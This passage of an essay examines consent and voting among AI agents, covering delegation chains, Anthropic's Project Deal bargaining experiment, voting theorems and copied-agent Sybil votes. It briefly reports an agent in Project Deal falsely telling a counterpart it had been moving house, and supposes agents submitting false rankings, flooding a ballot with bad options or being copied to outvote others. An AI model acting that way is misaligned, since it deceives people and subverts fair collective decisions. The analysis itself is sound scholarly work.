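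Authority is supposed to narrow as it passes down a chain, which *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) calls attenuation. Haklidir suggests measuring how far a chain has departed from this. If *S* is the set of actions that the person originally permitted and *C* is the set that the last robot treats as permitted, scope creep is 1 − |*C* ∩ *S*| / |*C*|. A delivery robot that treats ten actions as permitted, six of which the resident permitted, scores 0.4. Calculating the score requires a list of the actions in *S*, which an instruction such as "keep the house tidy" does not provide.

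Suppose the delivery robot belongs to a disposal company. Under the terms the hub accepted, the company would hold everything it collected for a day in case the customer wanted it back. The company has since changed those terms and now sells what it collects immediately. Kadaboina points out that Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, the two protocols agents commonly use to communicate with other agents and with tools, have no standard way to notify the calling agent of new terms or to record that it has accepted them. The resident would lose the day she had to ask for her things back without anyone in the house having agreed to the change. The hub may have changed as well. An operator can give an agent a different model or new tools without changing its name, so the software that acts on the terms may not be the software that accepted them.

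Then the resident comes home early, sees what is going on and tells the hub to stop. The hub stops, but the cleaning robot has already sent the order, and the delivery robot holds a token that is valid until evening. Her change of mind will have no effect unless the message reaches the delivery robot in time or that robot checks again before it drives off. If she had come home later, she would have seen only a tidy kitchen. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report from a workshop of thirty experts that a human supervisor may see only the final output, when the important events happened earlier in a delegated subtask.

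### Checking consent along the chain

Ibrahim and Li propose checking the whole chain of delegations at every request. Their system keeps a graph of who has delegated what to whom. When an agent tries to open a file, the system looks for a valid path of delegations back to a user and tests conditions such as the time or the network. If the user cancels a delegation near the top, agents further down should lose their access. Ibrahim and Li prove formally that adding these rules leaves an organisation's existing access rules intact, and they measure the extra computing time on large synthetic models. Such tests don't show whether the people at the top meant what the graph records.

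Kadaboina addresses consent to terms that change. The service publishes a numbered version of its policy, and the calling agent must record whether it understands and accepts each clause. Before each action, the agent also logs the relevant clause and its reasoning. It must consent again whenever the policy or its own model or tools change. Kadaboina ran a model checker, a program that explores every state a small system can reach, and found no violations in a version limited to three policy changes and two configuration changes. Kadaboina also ran 35 unit tests and a demonstration with two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the system blocked a request to profile customers' behaviour and allowed a statistical analysis.

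This is a reasonable start, but the calling agent reports its own configuration and assesses its own understanding, so a confused agent could still keep flawless records. Kadaboina also acknowledges that a language model may interpret the same policy differently at different times, and recommends a more predictable parser for real use.

Haklidir proposes that robots ask the person again when the risk is high enough. A risk score from 0 to 1 combines how irreversible the action is, how long ago the person consented, how many times robots have passed the task on, and how vague the permission was. In a worked example, a patient agreed three hours ago to help with "daily care", and a bedside robot is about to give medication. The score is 0.495, above the chosen threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask. The weights and threshold are illustrative, and a threshold of 0.5 would have let the robot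 proceed on the score alone. The proposal is safer for irreversible actions, such as throwing things away, because these always require fresh consent. Haklidir has not built the system, and the design does not yet handle a person who withdraws consent.

In these three evaluations, no one asked a person at the start of a chain whether she had agreed to what happened at the end.

### Sixty-nine people and their agents

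Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) asked people how they felt about what AI agents had agreed to on their behalf. In December 2025, Claude, the company's language model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents bargained with one another on the office chat system for a week, without going back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and handed over the goods.

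The company ran the market four times in parallel and honoured the deals from only one run. In two of the runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model, without knowing which model they had. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

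Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 was even-handed. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their overall results with Opus higher and 11 ranked their results with Haiku higher. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

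The fairness ratings support this better than the rankings do. A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, but it could also mean that people noticed a little. A ranking also reflects how much someone liked all their purchases and sales together, and a person may be happy with the whole set despite overpaying for half of it. Nobody really suffered from having Haiku, because everyone had Opus in the run that the company honoured.

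In the survey, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs, without telling them which model had produced which, and the fairness ratings still came out the same. Baronchelli comments that participants could see the deal they got but not the deal they might have got. That would be true in an ordinary market, but participants in the survey could see both.

This makes informed consent harder to claim. A surgeon explains the risks of one operation and the alternatives to it before the patient agrees. Someone who appoints an agent agrees in advance to a range of deals, and has to rely on knowing what the agent is like. The participants knew that Claude would bargain for them but not which Claude model, and the model affected their prices more than the bargaining style they asked for.

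Their permission was probably still valid. A client who hires a mediocre lawyer has to keep to the settlement the lawyer negotiates, and one participant's agent was within its authority when it bought him the same snowboard he already owned. But the fact that everyone agreed is weaker evidence that the terms were fair. If five laboratories' agents negotiate the cap, the result may depend partly on which laboratory paid for the best model. Disclosing the models would at least let a laboratory decide whether to trust the outcome, though Project Deal did not test whether this would help. People are not very careful even when they consent for themselves. Kadaboina built a system that required a consumer company's users to accept each new version of its terms, and the median user spent less than four seconds on the screen.

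Another employee, Mikaela, told her agent to buy a present for itself. It chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3, and Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf.

### Could the agent consent for itself?

Hobbes would have considered Mikaela the buyer of the ping-pong balls. He thought an overseer could represent a bridge and receive money for its upkeep, but only with authority from the bridge's owners, since a bridge cannot authorise anyone. Children could not authorise actions either, although they might later judge an action reasonable and so make it their own. An AI agent does not grow up as a child does. A later model could approve of an earlier model's promise, but that would be more like approving of someone else's promise than its own.

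It is an open question whether any AI system has interests that its consent could protect. If none does, an agent's "I agree" only records what happened. If some future system does have such interests, and the laboratory wants its agreement to work on the cluster, the usual conditions of valid consent would apply to it too.

*Capacity* seems the easiest condition to meet, but it involves more than understanding the terms. Current agents can explain a contract clause by clause, and will certainly spend more effort on it than a user who clicks "agree" within seconds. However, someone who makes a promise normally expects to be there when it falls due, while an agent instance may exist only for minutes and leave its successor to read about the promise in a file. Consent should also express a fairly stable view, and some agents change their votes when only the wording changes.

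An agent's information comes largely from its operator, who can leave things out. The agent may remember nothing the operator told it last week. It can also be mistaken about its own situation, which makes it hard for it to judge how an agreement will affect it. While arranging an outing with a colleague's dog in Project Deal, one agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online.

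Copies of an agent raise a difficulty that has no close human parallel. If an employer asks a hundred people to take a job and ninety refuse, it can hire the other ten. If an operator asks a hundred copies of an agent and ninety refuse, it can rely on the other ten acceptances in the same way only if each copy is a separate party. If the party is the model they all share, it has mostly refused. The operator can also keep asking new copies. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of accepting, asking twenty will produce at least one acceptance about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A person who gave in at the twentieth request could reasonably complain of pressure, but a new copy does not know about the nineteen earlier refusals.

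*Voluntariness* requires that the agent could have refused without suffering for it. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, but this does not let them leave their job. A system that cannot leave is in the position of Hume's passenger on the ship. A developer can also respond to a refusal by retraining the system until it accepts, which would seriously harm the system if it has an interest in keeping its values.

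### Willing servants

A developer may not need to retrain a system that it made willing from the start. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), the philosopher Steve Petersen argued that it would be permissible to create people, organic or artificial, who by nature want to do work that others find unpleasant. A robot that loves doing laundry would get what it wants out of life. Nobody chooses their deepest desires, and humans got theirs through evolution. It is also hard to say whom the designer has harmed, because a robot with quite different desires would arguably have been a different robot.

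Schwitzgebel and Garza worry about how convenient this is for the designer. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) they discuss a conscious probe whose makers built it to want to go on the mission that will destroy it in the Sun. They argue that any AI deserving the same moral consideration as a human should have enough self-respect to appreciate its own worth, and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers gave it. Such an AI could enjoy serving people, as long as it could come to a different view. Bales goes further in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), which argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

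If the only complaint is that someone else chose the servant's desires, Petersen's side has a good reply. Parents also try to shape their children's desires, and some farmers' children grow up to love farming. But parents have much less control than a designer does, and their child can leave for the city. The designer picks the desire for the designer's own benefit and can remove doubts that might have led the servant to reconsider. This difference is a reason to side with Schwitzgebel and Garza, even for someone who thinks the laundry robot has a good life.

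The objection is stronger on the narrower question of consent than on whether it is right to make such a system. People who enjoy their jobs may still turn down a pay cut, so their acceptance of a contract is some evidence that its terms are acceptable. A servant designed to accept whatever its owner proposes would agree to a cap of ten hours, or two, or none. Its agreement is no evidence that the terms are acceptable, because the owner had guaranteed that agreement before proposing any terms.

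Hobbes thought that when an actor does wrong on the author's orders, the blame falls on the author, but only if the actor had earlier promised to obey. An AI system designed to obey has made no such promise.

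## What gives a majority vote authority over those who lost?

Suppose every laboratory on the shared cluster has authorised its agent to vote, so nobody disputes whose wishes each vote represents. Four agents vote for the cap and one votes against it. If the rules required all five to agree, no laboratory would be bound by a cap that its agent had rejected. Unanimity is therefore the voting rule closest to consent. The usual objection is that groups that rely on it get little done.

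### The price of a veto

In "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compare voting rules from the standpoint of one person who must choose a rule before knowing what decisions it will produce. She weighs external costs, which are what she expects to lose from other people's decisions, against decision costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement plus the value of good bargains that fall through.

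External costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree. If any single resident could order street repairs at the town's expense, each would order them for his own street, and the town would spend far too much on roads. If every resident had to agree, nobody could impose a cost on an unwilling neighbour. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter, argues that no weaker rule removes this risk completely.

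The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise with the number who must agree, and the increase is steep near unanimity. If three of five members must agree and one asks too much, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity there is no one else to turn to, so any voter can withhold consent and try to keep the whole gain.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. These invented figures give the machine hours that one of five laboratories might expect to lose in a month:

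| Laboratories that must agree | Lost to others' decisions | Lost to bargaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

A simple majority is best here. Buchanan and Tullock thought different decisions called for different rules. Someone who feared the group might confiscate her property would want a rule close to unanimity, even if it made agreement slow.

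### Cheap bargaining and stubborn agents

Software agents can bargain day and night at very little cost. If they cut every bargaining time in the table by nine tenths, unanimity would take only 1.6 hours and would become the best rule. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, hopes for something like this in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle conflicts such as pollution privately if bargaining were cheap. A developer's agent could find the price at which every homeowner in a street would accept a new building. *The Coasean Singularity?* also expects agents to dramatically reduce the cost of making deals, though it warns of congestion and obscure pricing.

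Krier recognises that one homeowner might demand an absurd price. He suggests that each homeowner privately enter the lowest sum he would accept. Software would then turn these sums into a single offer to the developer. Everyone would receive the same price, so a homeowner who exaggerated would mostly risk losing the deal.

Negotiation is unlikely to work in a large group where everyone keeps a veto. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement, when only each person knows what the decision is worth to him. They proved that, if these values are independent, the probability of agreeing to a worthwhile change falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that the change is worthwhile. Roughly, what one person says the decision is worth to him hardly affects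 whether a large deal goes ahead, but it can still affect what he gets from it, so he has little reason to be honest, and negotiating faster does not change that.

Krier also proposes taxing each owner on the price they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive. But an owner who must pay to keep refusing no longer has the free veto that made unanimity resemble consent.

Holdouts can occur even when no one has private information. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models players dividing a fixed sum. Before each round, a player can commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen share, and the commitment holds with a known probability. Under unanimity, an equilibrium with wasteful delay always exists, and an efficient one exists only if commitments are likely enough to hold and the group is small enough. If the rule requires all but one player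 to agree, every equilibrium is efficient, because anyone who demands too much may be left out of the deal.

Miettinen and Vanberg mention that a party can commit itself by sending a delegate with a limited mandate that others can see. An AI agent with fixed instructions never to accept less than ten hours a day is such a delegate, and rivals may take its limit more seriously than they would a person's bluff, which may make holding out easier. Agents can also miss a deal without anyone being greedy. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two.

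*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) tested majority rule and unanimity in 24 situations where the parties' interests conflicted. Majority rule changed the existing arrangement 15 times. Unanimity changed it only twice, both times to everyone's benefit. Decisions that shut a party out and harmed it were also much less common under unanimity. In another 60 games under unanimity, the researchers compared two versions of a reminder to the agents, one of which included counts. Twenty-six games produced a mutually beneficial change only with the counts, and one did so only without them. Some of the missed agreements therefore came from how the agents handled information, which better prompts might fix.

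Quick bargaining is a good reason to require a larger majority, but a weaker reason to give everyone a veto. Suppose that holdouts account for 10 of the 16 hours lost under unanimity in the table, and that software reduces only the time lost to other bargaining. The laboratories would then lose 10.6 hours under unanimity, but only 3.6 if four of the five had to agree.

### What the theorems prove

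In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes.
- Exchanging two voters' ballots does not change the result.
- It treats the two options alike, so neither has an advantage from the start.
- If an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

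Requiring four of the five laboratories to agree violates the third condition, because it favours leaving things as they are. A group may have good reason to favour the existing arrangement, but May's theorem makes that preference explicit.

The political scientist Douglas Rae defended majority rule on different grounds. He argued that if every voter is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, and all vote independently, simple majority rule gives each voter the best chance of getting her way. Michael Taylor proved this in 1969. In a group of five, a voter gets her way about 69% of the time under simple majority, 62.5% if four must agree, and 53% under unanimity. Under unanimity she can veto every change she dislikes, but the other four voters block nearly every change she wants.

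This calculation treats an unwanted change as no worse than missing a wanted one. It would not persuade a laboratory that could lose a year's work through one bad vote.

Majority voting has a further problem when there are more than two options. Suppose three laboratories choose between equal shares, priority for urgent jobs and an auction. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers priority, then the auction, then equal shares. The third prefers the auction, then equal shares, then priority. Different majorities prefer equal shares to priority, priority to the auction, and the auction to equal shares. If the group votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the remaining option, the remaining option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

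Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, no method of turning their rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
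- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

A group can escape the result if its members' preferences have some structure. Suppose five laboratories want caps of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 20 hours, and each prefers figures closer to its own. The middle figure, 10 hours, then beats every alternative in a direct vote. Duncan Black described this kind of case in the 1940s. A vote on the size of a cap may therefore produce a clear winner even if, in votes on what kind of rule to have, every option loses to some other option.

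In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related result about honest voting. It applies to any rule that uses ranked ballots to select one winner without chance, allows voters to submit any ranking, and lets at least three different options win. Under such a rule, unless one voter dictates the result, there is some situation where a voter does better by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not imply that this happens often, or that voters can easily tell when lying would help. But an AI agent that could predict the other ballots might search for a useful lie quickly.

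None of these theorems establishes a duty to comply. May's theorem shows how majority rule treats voters and options equally, but showing that this equality binds the losers takes further argument. Arrow's theorem does not make democratic decisions illegitimate, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks losers must comply because the vote has revealed what the group as a whole wants, since in a cycle the group may have no overall preference. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks losers must comply because everybody had an equal say, though they must still explain who may set the order of the votes. All four results also take the list of voters as given.

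### When the votes do not add up

A group can contradict itself even on yes-or-no questions. For example, three agents might have to decide whether to suspend a laboratory's jobs. They may do so only if the laboratory exceeded the cap *and* this delayed someone else's work.

| | Exceeded the cap? | Delayed others? | Suspend the jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
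| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The group suspends the jobs if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes directly on the conclusion. Both procedures use majority rule, so a coordinator that collected all nine answers could cite the votes to defend either outcome.

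In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the difficulty is general for connected questions of this kind. No procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, treats the voters alike and treats the questions alike. A group may do better by giving up equal treatment of the questions, for instance by voting only on the premises and accepting the conclusion that follows even when most members reject it.

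This affects whether a group can count as an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit set three conditions, which List repeats in *Q&A* (2026), an interview by Franklin and Rachman. The group must represent its surroundings in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. A crowd moving through a square does not qualify, because it is not organised to do these things. A group also needs a way to keep its judgments consistent, or its plans may rest on claims it denies elsewhere.

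The three agents could meet these conditions if they kept shared records and used a fixed procedure to settle contradictions. The suspended laboratory might then reasonably treat the decision as the group's rather than as the work of two separate agents. But this would not give the group authority over the laboratory, since a criminal gang can also have beliefs and goals of its own and still have no right to command anyone.

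### Why a loser might owe compliance

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that citizens who vote properly give their opinions about the common good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a properly conducted vote reveals what the common good requires, so the minority learn that they were wrong and, by complying, follow their own corrected judgment. This argument works only if the vote is reliable. A laboratory with strong evidence that the four miscounted the available hours has little reason to change its mind. The Condorcet jury theorem, which bears on the question of who should be counted, gives conditions under which a majority is likely to be right.

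Philosophers who doubt that losers will always come to agree have looked for another reason for them to comply. The simplest reason offered is that the procedure was fair. Estlund objects that tossing a coin is also fair. If fairness were all that mattered, the laboratories could have decided whether to have the cap by tossing a coin instead of voting.

Thomas Christiano replies that people need a decision that publicly treats them as equals. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues roughly as follows. People who share institutions have equally important interests, but those interests conflict, and people disagree about what justice requires. Everyone can make mistakes and tends to overrate the interests they know best. If one person imposed his idea of equality, the others would have good reason to suspect him of favouring himself. But everyone, even those who dislike the result,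 can see that an equal say treats them as equals. A loser who defies the vote puts her judgment above everyone else's and so treats them as inferiors.

A coin toss gives each laboratory an equal chance but takes no account of what any of them think, so Christiano can explain why a vote is better. He also argues that a majority has no authority to take away others' equal say, and that it loses its authority if it violates basic liberties.

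Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a complaint against being subordinate to others. If one laboratory could set the cap as it pleased, the others would be subordinate to it, even if the cap were generous. When all have an equal opportunity to influence the decision, the losers must accept a result they dislike, but they are not subordinate to anyone. A coin toss would not make them subordinate either, so Kolodny needs another reason why the group should vote.

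Both arguments are about people, but they apply naturally to the laboratories behind the agents. Under either argument, equal ballots would not be enough if one laboratory had much more influence before the vote. In Anthropic's market experiment, people represented by the weaker model got worse prices and mostly failed to notice. Similarly, a laboratory with a weaker agent might have the same single vote as the others but lose most of the negotiations that decide which proposals reach the ballot.

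Estlund requires a vote, like a jury, to be better than a coin flip at finding good answers, and he requires that people with reasonable but different views be able to accept that it is. The second requirement rules out letting the best forecaster among the five agents decide, because people could reasonably disagree about which agent that is. Estlund then uses his idea of normative consent to argue that it would be wrong to refuse the authority of a procedure that meets both requirements.

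His account is strongest when the group is voting on a question it could get wrong, such as how many hours are available before jobs start to fail. If any cap between eight and twelve hours would be fair and workable, and the laboratories just prefer different figures, it is hard to say what doing better than chance would mean. Christiano's and Kolodny's reasons seem to fit that choice better, because they do not require the winning figure to be the best.

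Democratic instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson reject all of this and judge procedures by their results. They would say a laboratory has no complaint about being denied a vote if this leads to a more just distribution overall. That may be acceptable when copies of one model are solving a maths problem for a single owner, but it is much less acceptable when five owners disagree about what a just distribution is, because somebody would have to settle that question before deciding who could vote on it.

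### Losing every time

An equal vote is worth little to someone who never wins. Suppose four laboratories do similar work and their agents always vote together, so the fifth laboratory loses on the cap, the maintenance schedule and the choice of software. On Rae's assumptions, its chance of losing ten votes in a row would be (5/16)¹⁰, or about one in 113,000. If that happens, Rae's argument almost certainly doesn't apply to this group, because the votes are not independent.

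Christiano accepts that a permanent minority limits the authority of democracy. The minority's members live in a world that others have arranged entirely to suit themselves, and nobody could see this as treating the minority as equals. This can happen even if the majority never violates anyone's rights and no single decision is especially unfair.

One reply is that losing repeatedly is not in itself an injustice. People who want to enslave their neighbours ought to lose every time. So the fifth laboratory has to show that it is losing on matters where its interests deserve weight. It could probably show this for a maintenance schedule that always interrupts its longest jobs. Another reply is that majorities in practice contain groups with different priorities. The fifth laboratory could support another laboratory's choice of software in return for a better schedule, and so might win on the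 matters it cares about most.

This kind of exchange depends on alliances being fairly loose. AI agents could make them looser by searching through many possible trades, but agents with fixed instructions might also vote together indefinitely. Kumar and colleagues found that one model's agents formed coalitions only when they had a memory of earlier rounds. Deleting their memory might prevent a lasting bloc, but it would also prevent the fifth agent from building the trust it needs to make a deal.

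The group could instead give minorities a veto over some decisions. But every veto favours the existing arrangement, and if that arrangement already gives the fifth laboratory half the machine, the other four need a change. A better-designed veto would depend on how many people object and how strongly, compared with objections to the alternatives.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules of this kind for "collective consent". Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The rule then determines which options, if any, are acceptable to the group. If there are several, the group uses another procedure to choose among them.

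The simplest rule is an *approval threshold*, under which an option passes if at least a fixed fraction α of voters approve it. Dong and colleagues prove that, given a few mild requirements, threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option without considering the others. But a threshold treats a few scattered, weak objections the same as those of a united minority that thinks the option is close to the worst possible.

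The *disapproval veto core* allows a united minority to rule out its worst options, roughly in proportion to its size. Suppose there are *m* options. A group *S* can block option *X* if nobody in the group approves *X* and

|*B*| / *m* > 1 − |*S*| / *n*,

where *B* is the set of options that every member of *S* prefers to *X*. A group with 40% of the voters can therefore block an option if all its members disapprove of it and agree that more than 60% of the options are better.

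The *approval-weighted veto core* compares the objectors with the people who approve *X*, instead of with all voters. If *a* people approve *X*, then a group that disapproves of it can block it when

|*S*| / *a* > 1 − |*B*| / *m*.

An option that nobody approves is blocked automatically.

Suppose that ten voters consider five options. Six approve *X*, which is enough to pass a majority threshold. The other four disapprove of *X* and rank it last. Since they prefer the other four options to it, |*B*|/*m* is 4/5, which exceeds 1 − 4/10, so they block *X* under the disapproval veto core. They also block it under the approval-weighted version, since 4/6 exceeds 1 − 4/5.

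The two veto rules differ when fewer voters object. If everyone else approves *X*, three of the ten voters must rank *X* last to block it under the disapproval veto core, but only two must do so under the approval-weighted version. On the cluster, suppose the laboratories consider five possible caps, and the fifth laboratory disapproves of the winning cap and ranks it last. It cannot block that cap under the disapproval veto core, because 4/5 does not exceed 1 − 1/5, but it can under the approval-weighted version, because the other four approve the cap and 1/4 exceeds 1/5.

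The disapproval veto core protects united minorities but does not require an option to have much support, so an option that most people dislike for different reasons can pass. Under the approval-weighted version, every option that passes has the approval of at least half the voters, because if the objectors outnumber the supporters, |*S*|/*a* is greater than one and they can always block the option.

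Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One contained 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, a majority threshold let through at least one answer that the disapproval veto core would have blocked. In 52, the disapproval veto core let through an answer that fewer than half of the people approved. The approval-weighted version did neither, as the mathematics guarantees. The tests show that these problems arise with realistic preferences, but not whether people would accept being bound by the results.

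The rules assume that voters answer truthfully. An agent that mildly disliked *X* could rank it last to gain a veto. The supporters of *X* could also weaken a veto by adding options to the list. In the example with ten voters, suppose they add two terrible options that all four objectors rank below *X*. The objectors now prefer only four of the seven options to *X*, and 4/7 is less than 6/10, so they can no longer block *X* under the disapproval veto core. Under the approval-weighted version, they can block *X* until its supporters have added seven such options. An AI agent can write seven bad proposals in a few seconds, so a group that uses either rule would need to control who can add to the list.

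"Collective consent" is also too strong a term for what these rules provide. A lone objector in a group of ten who ranks *X* last still loses under both rules. She has not consented to *X*, so if she has a duty to comply, it must come from something like equality or fairness.

### How people take a defeat

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision "losers' consent", which is legitimacy in the descriptive sense. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could increase losers' consent in an experiment with 181 people in the United States.

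Participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic workers. The researchers assigned them to four groups. The first group spoke to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions, and later used a visual display of other participants. The second had only the interview, the third had only the display, and the fourth had neither. The display placed each interviewed person on a chart by their level of support for the proposal, as predicted by a language model. Users had to look at three people with different views, and could hear them describe their experiences in their own voices.

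Everyone then saw a decision that went against their own vote. The researchers had arranged this in advance and chosen the people on the display so that their average opinion matched the decision.

People who used the display trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and said they understood it better (by 0.77). The effect on their willingness to comply was smaller (0.34), and the evidence for it was weaker (*p* = 0.06). Their support for the policies hardly changed. The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on most other measures. The display also raised trust much less among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and reacted worse when they lost.

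The researchers had fixed the result, so the extra trust cannot have come from people correctly recognising a fair vote. The display made a decision easier to accept without giving it any authority. Participants also didn't have to live with a new minimum wage or hiring rule, so they gave up nothing by saying they would comply.

The experiment is more relevant to the staff of the losing laboratory than to its agent. A developer can instruct an agent to accept losing a vote, but the people whose jobs must wait may want the other four laboratories to explain why they voted for the cap. An honest version of the display could show the staff those reasons, and if the reasons were poor, the staff would at least know what to object to.

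## Who should be counted when voters can be copied?

The theorems about voting all start from a fixed list of voters. On the shared cluster, that list is easy to change. Suppose the fifth laboratory, which lost the vote on the cap by four to one, starts four more instances of its agent and registers each as a voter. It now holds five of the nine votes and can repeal the cap without persuading anyone.

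The other laboratories might call a vote on whether the new instances count. If all nine agents take part, the copies will vote to admit themselves. If only the original five take part, the group has excluded the copies before deciding whether they count. A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote in it, because the group needs that answer before it can count the ballots. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

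### Those affected and those bound

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This all-affected principle is hard to apply because who is affected can depend on the result. If the cap passes, a hospital's long analysis may take an extra month and its patients will have to wait, but if the cap fails, they lose nothing. To give votes only to the people a decision actually affects, we would need to know the result before the vote. Goodin concludes that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should have a vote, and he accepts that this would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything.

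The main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote only to those who would have to obey the decision. Under it, only the five laboratories would vote on the cap, because the hospital's patients don't have to comply with anything. But this principle lets a group harm outsiders without hearing from them. If the five laboratories agree to run noisy cooling fans all night, neighbours who can't sleep have no vote, because the agreement doesn't require them to do anything.

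The all-subjected principle seems better suited to the question of when a decision binds someone, since it gives a say to the people from whom the group demands obedience. The neighbours could have other protections, such as compensation or a noise limit that the group cannot vote away. Neither principle gives the fifth laboratory's copies much claim to a say, because they add no one whose work the cap would delay and no organisation that would have to comply with it. They would have a claim only if each instance were a party in its own right rather than a delegate of the laboratory.

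### Making extra votes useless

Computer scientists call a false or duplicate identity a Sybil, after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. John Douceur's 2002 paper "The Sybil Attack" showed that, under realistic conditions, a network cannot keep Sybils out unless some trusted body vouches for identities.

One response is to choose a *false-name-proof* voting rule, under which nobody gains by casting extra votes. For example, if the cap passes only when every ballot supports it, one ballot against it has the same effect as five, so the fifth laboratory has no reason to copy its agent.

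The same idea can work for a vote on the size of the cap. If the laboratories want 6, 8, 10, 12 and 20 hours and the middle figure wins, the cap is 10. But if the laboratory that wants 20 hours casts five ballots, the middle of the nine figures is 20. Choosing the lowest figure would prevent this, because extra ballots could only lower the cap, and no laboratory wants a cap below the lowest figure requested. The drawback is that the laboratory that wants 6 hours would always get its way.

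In "Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules" (2008), Vincent Conitzer assumed that voters can cast any number of extra votes at no cost and without detection. He looked for rules under which voters gain nothing by doing so, the options are treated alike, and no voter is worse off for taking part. With two options, the most responsive such rule follows the ballots if they are unanimous and otherwise tosses a coin. Even if a thousand voters favoured the cap, a single opponent could reduce its chance of passing to a half. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that no rule can meet all these conditions without using chance if voters may rank the options in any order.

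Groups can do better if extra votes cost something. Liad Wagman and Conitzer showed, also in 2008, that a false-name-proof rule for two options can then pick the majority's choice with a probability approaching one as the number of voters grows. Rules that also withstand groups of voters who share the cost do much worse. An AI agent may cost only pennies to copy, so the cluster's operator would have to impose a cost, perhaps by charging for each registration. The charge would have to exceed what a firm could gain from an extra vote, and the smallest laboratory would have to pay it too.

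"False-Name-Proofness in Social Networks" (2010), a later paper by Conitzer and several co-authors, uses the connections between accounts to exclude those linked to trusted accounts only through a few others. This method would probably exclude the fifth laboratory's copies, since nobody else vouches for them, but it would also exclude an honest newcomer whom only one member knows.

### Living with some false votes

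Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon accept that some Sybils will vote, and they try to limit what those Sybils can do. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes their two guarantees. *Sybil safety* means that Sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters. *Sybil liveness* means that the genuine voters can change it against the will of the Sybils.

Safety requires a supermajority. Let σ be the Sybils' share of all votes. If every Sybil and half of the genuine voters support a change, its total support is

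σ + (1 − σ)/2 = (1 + σ)/2.

The group must therefore require support from more than (1 + σ)/2 of all voters. The genuine voters make up 1 − σ of the total, so they can reach that level by themselves only if 1 − σ > (1 + σ)/2, which means σ must be below one third.

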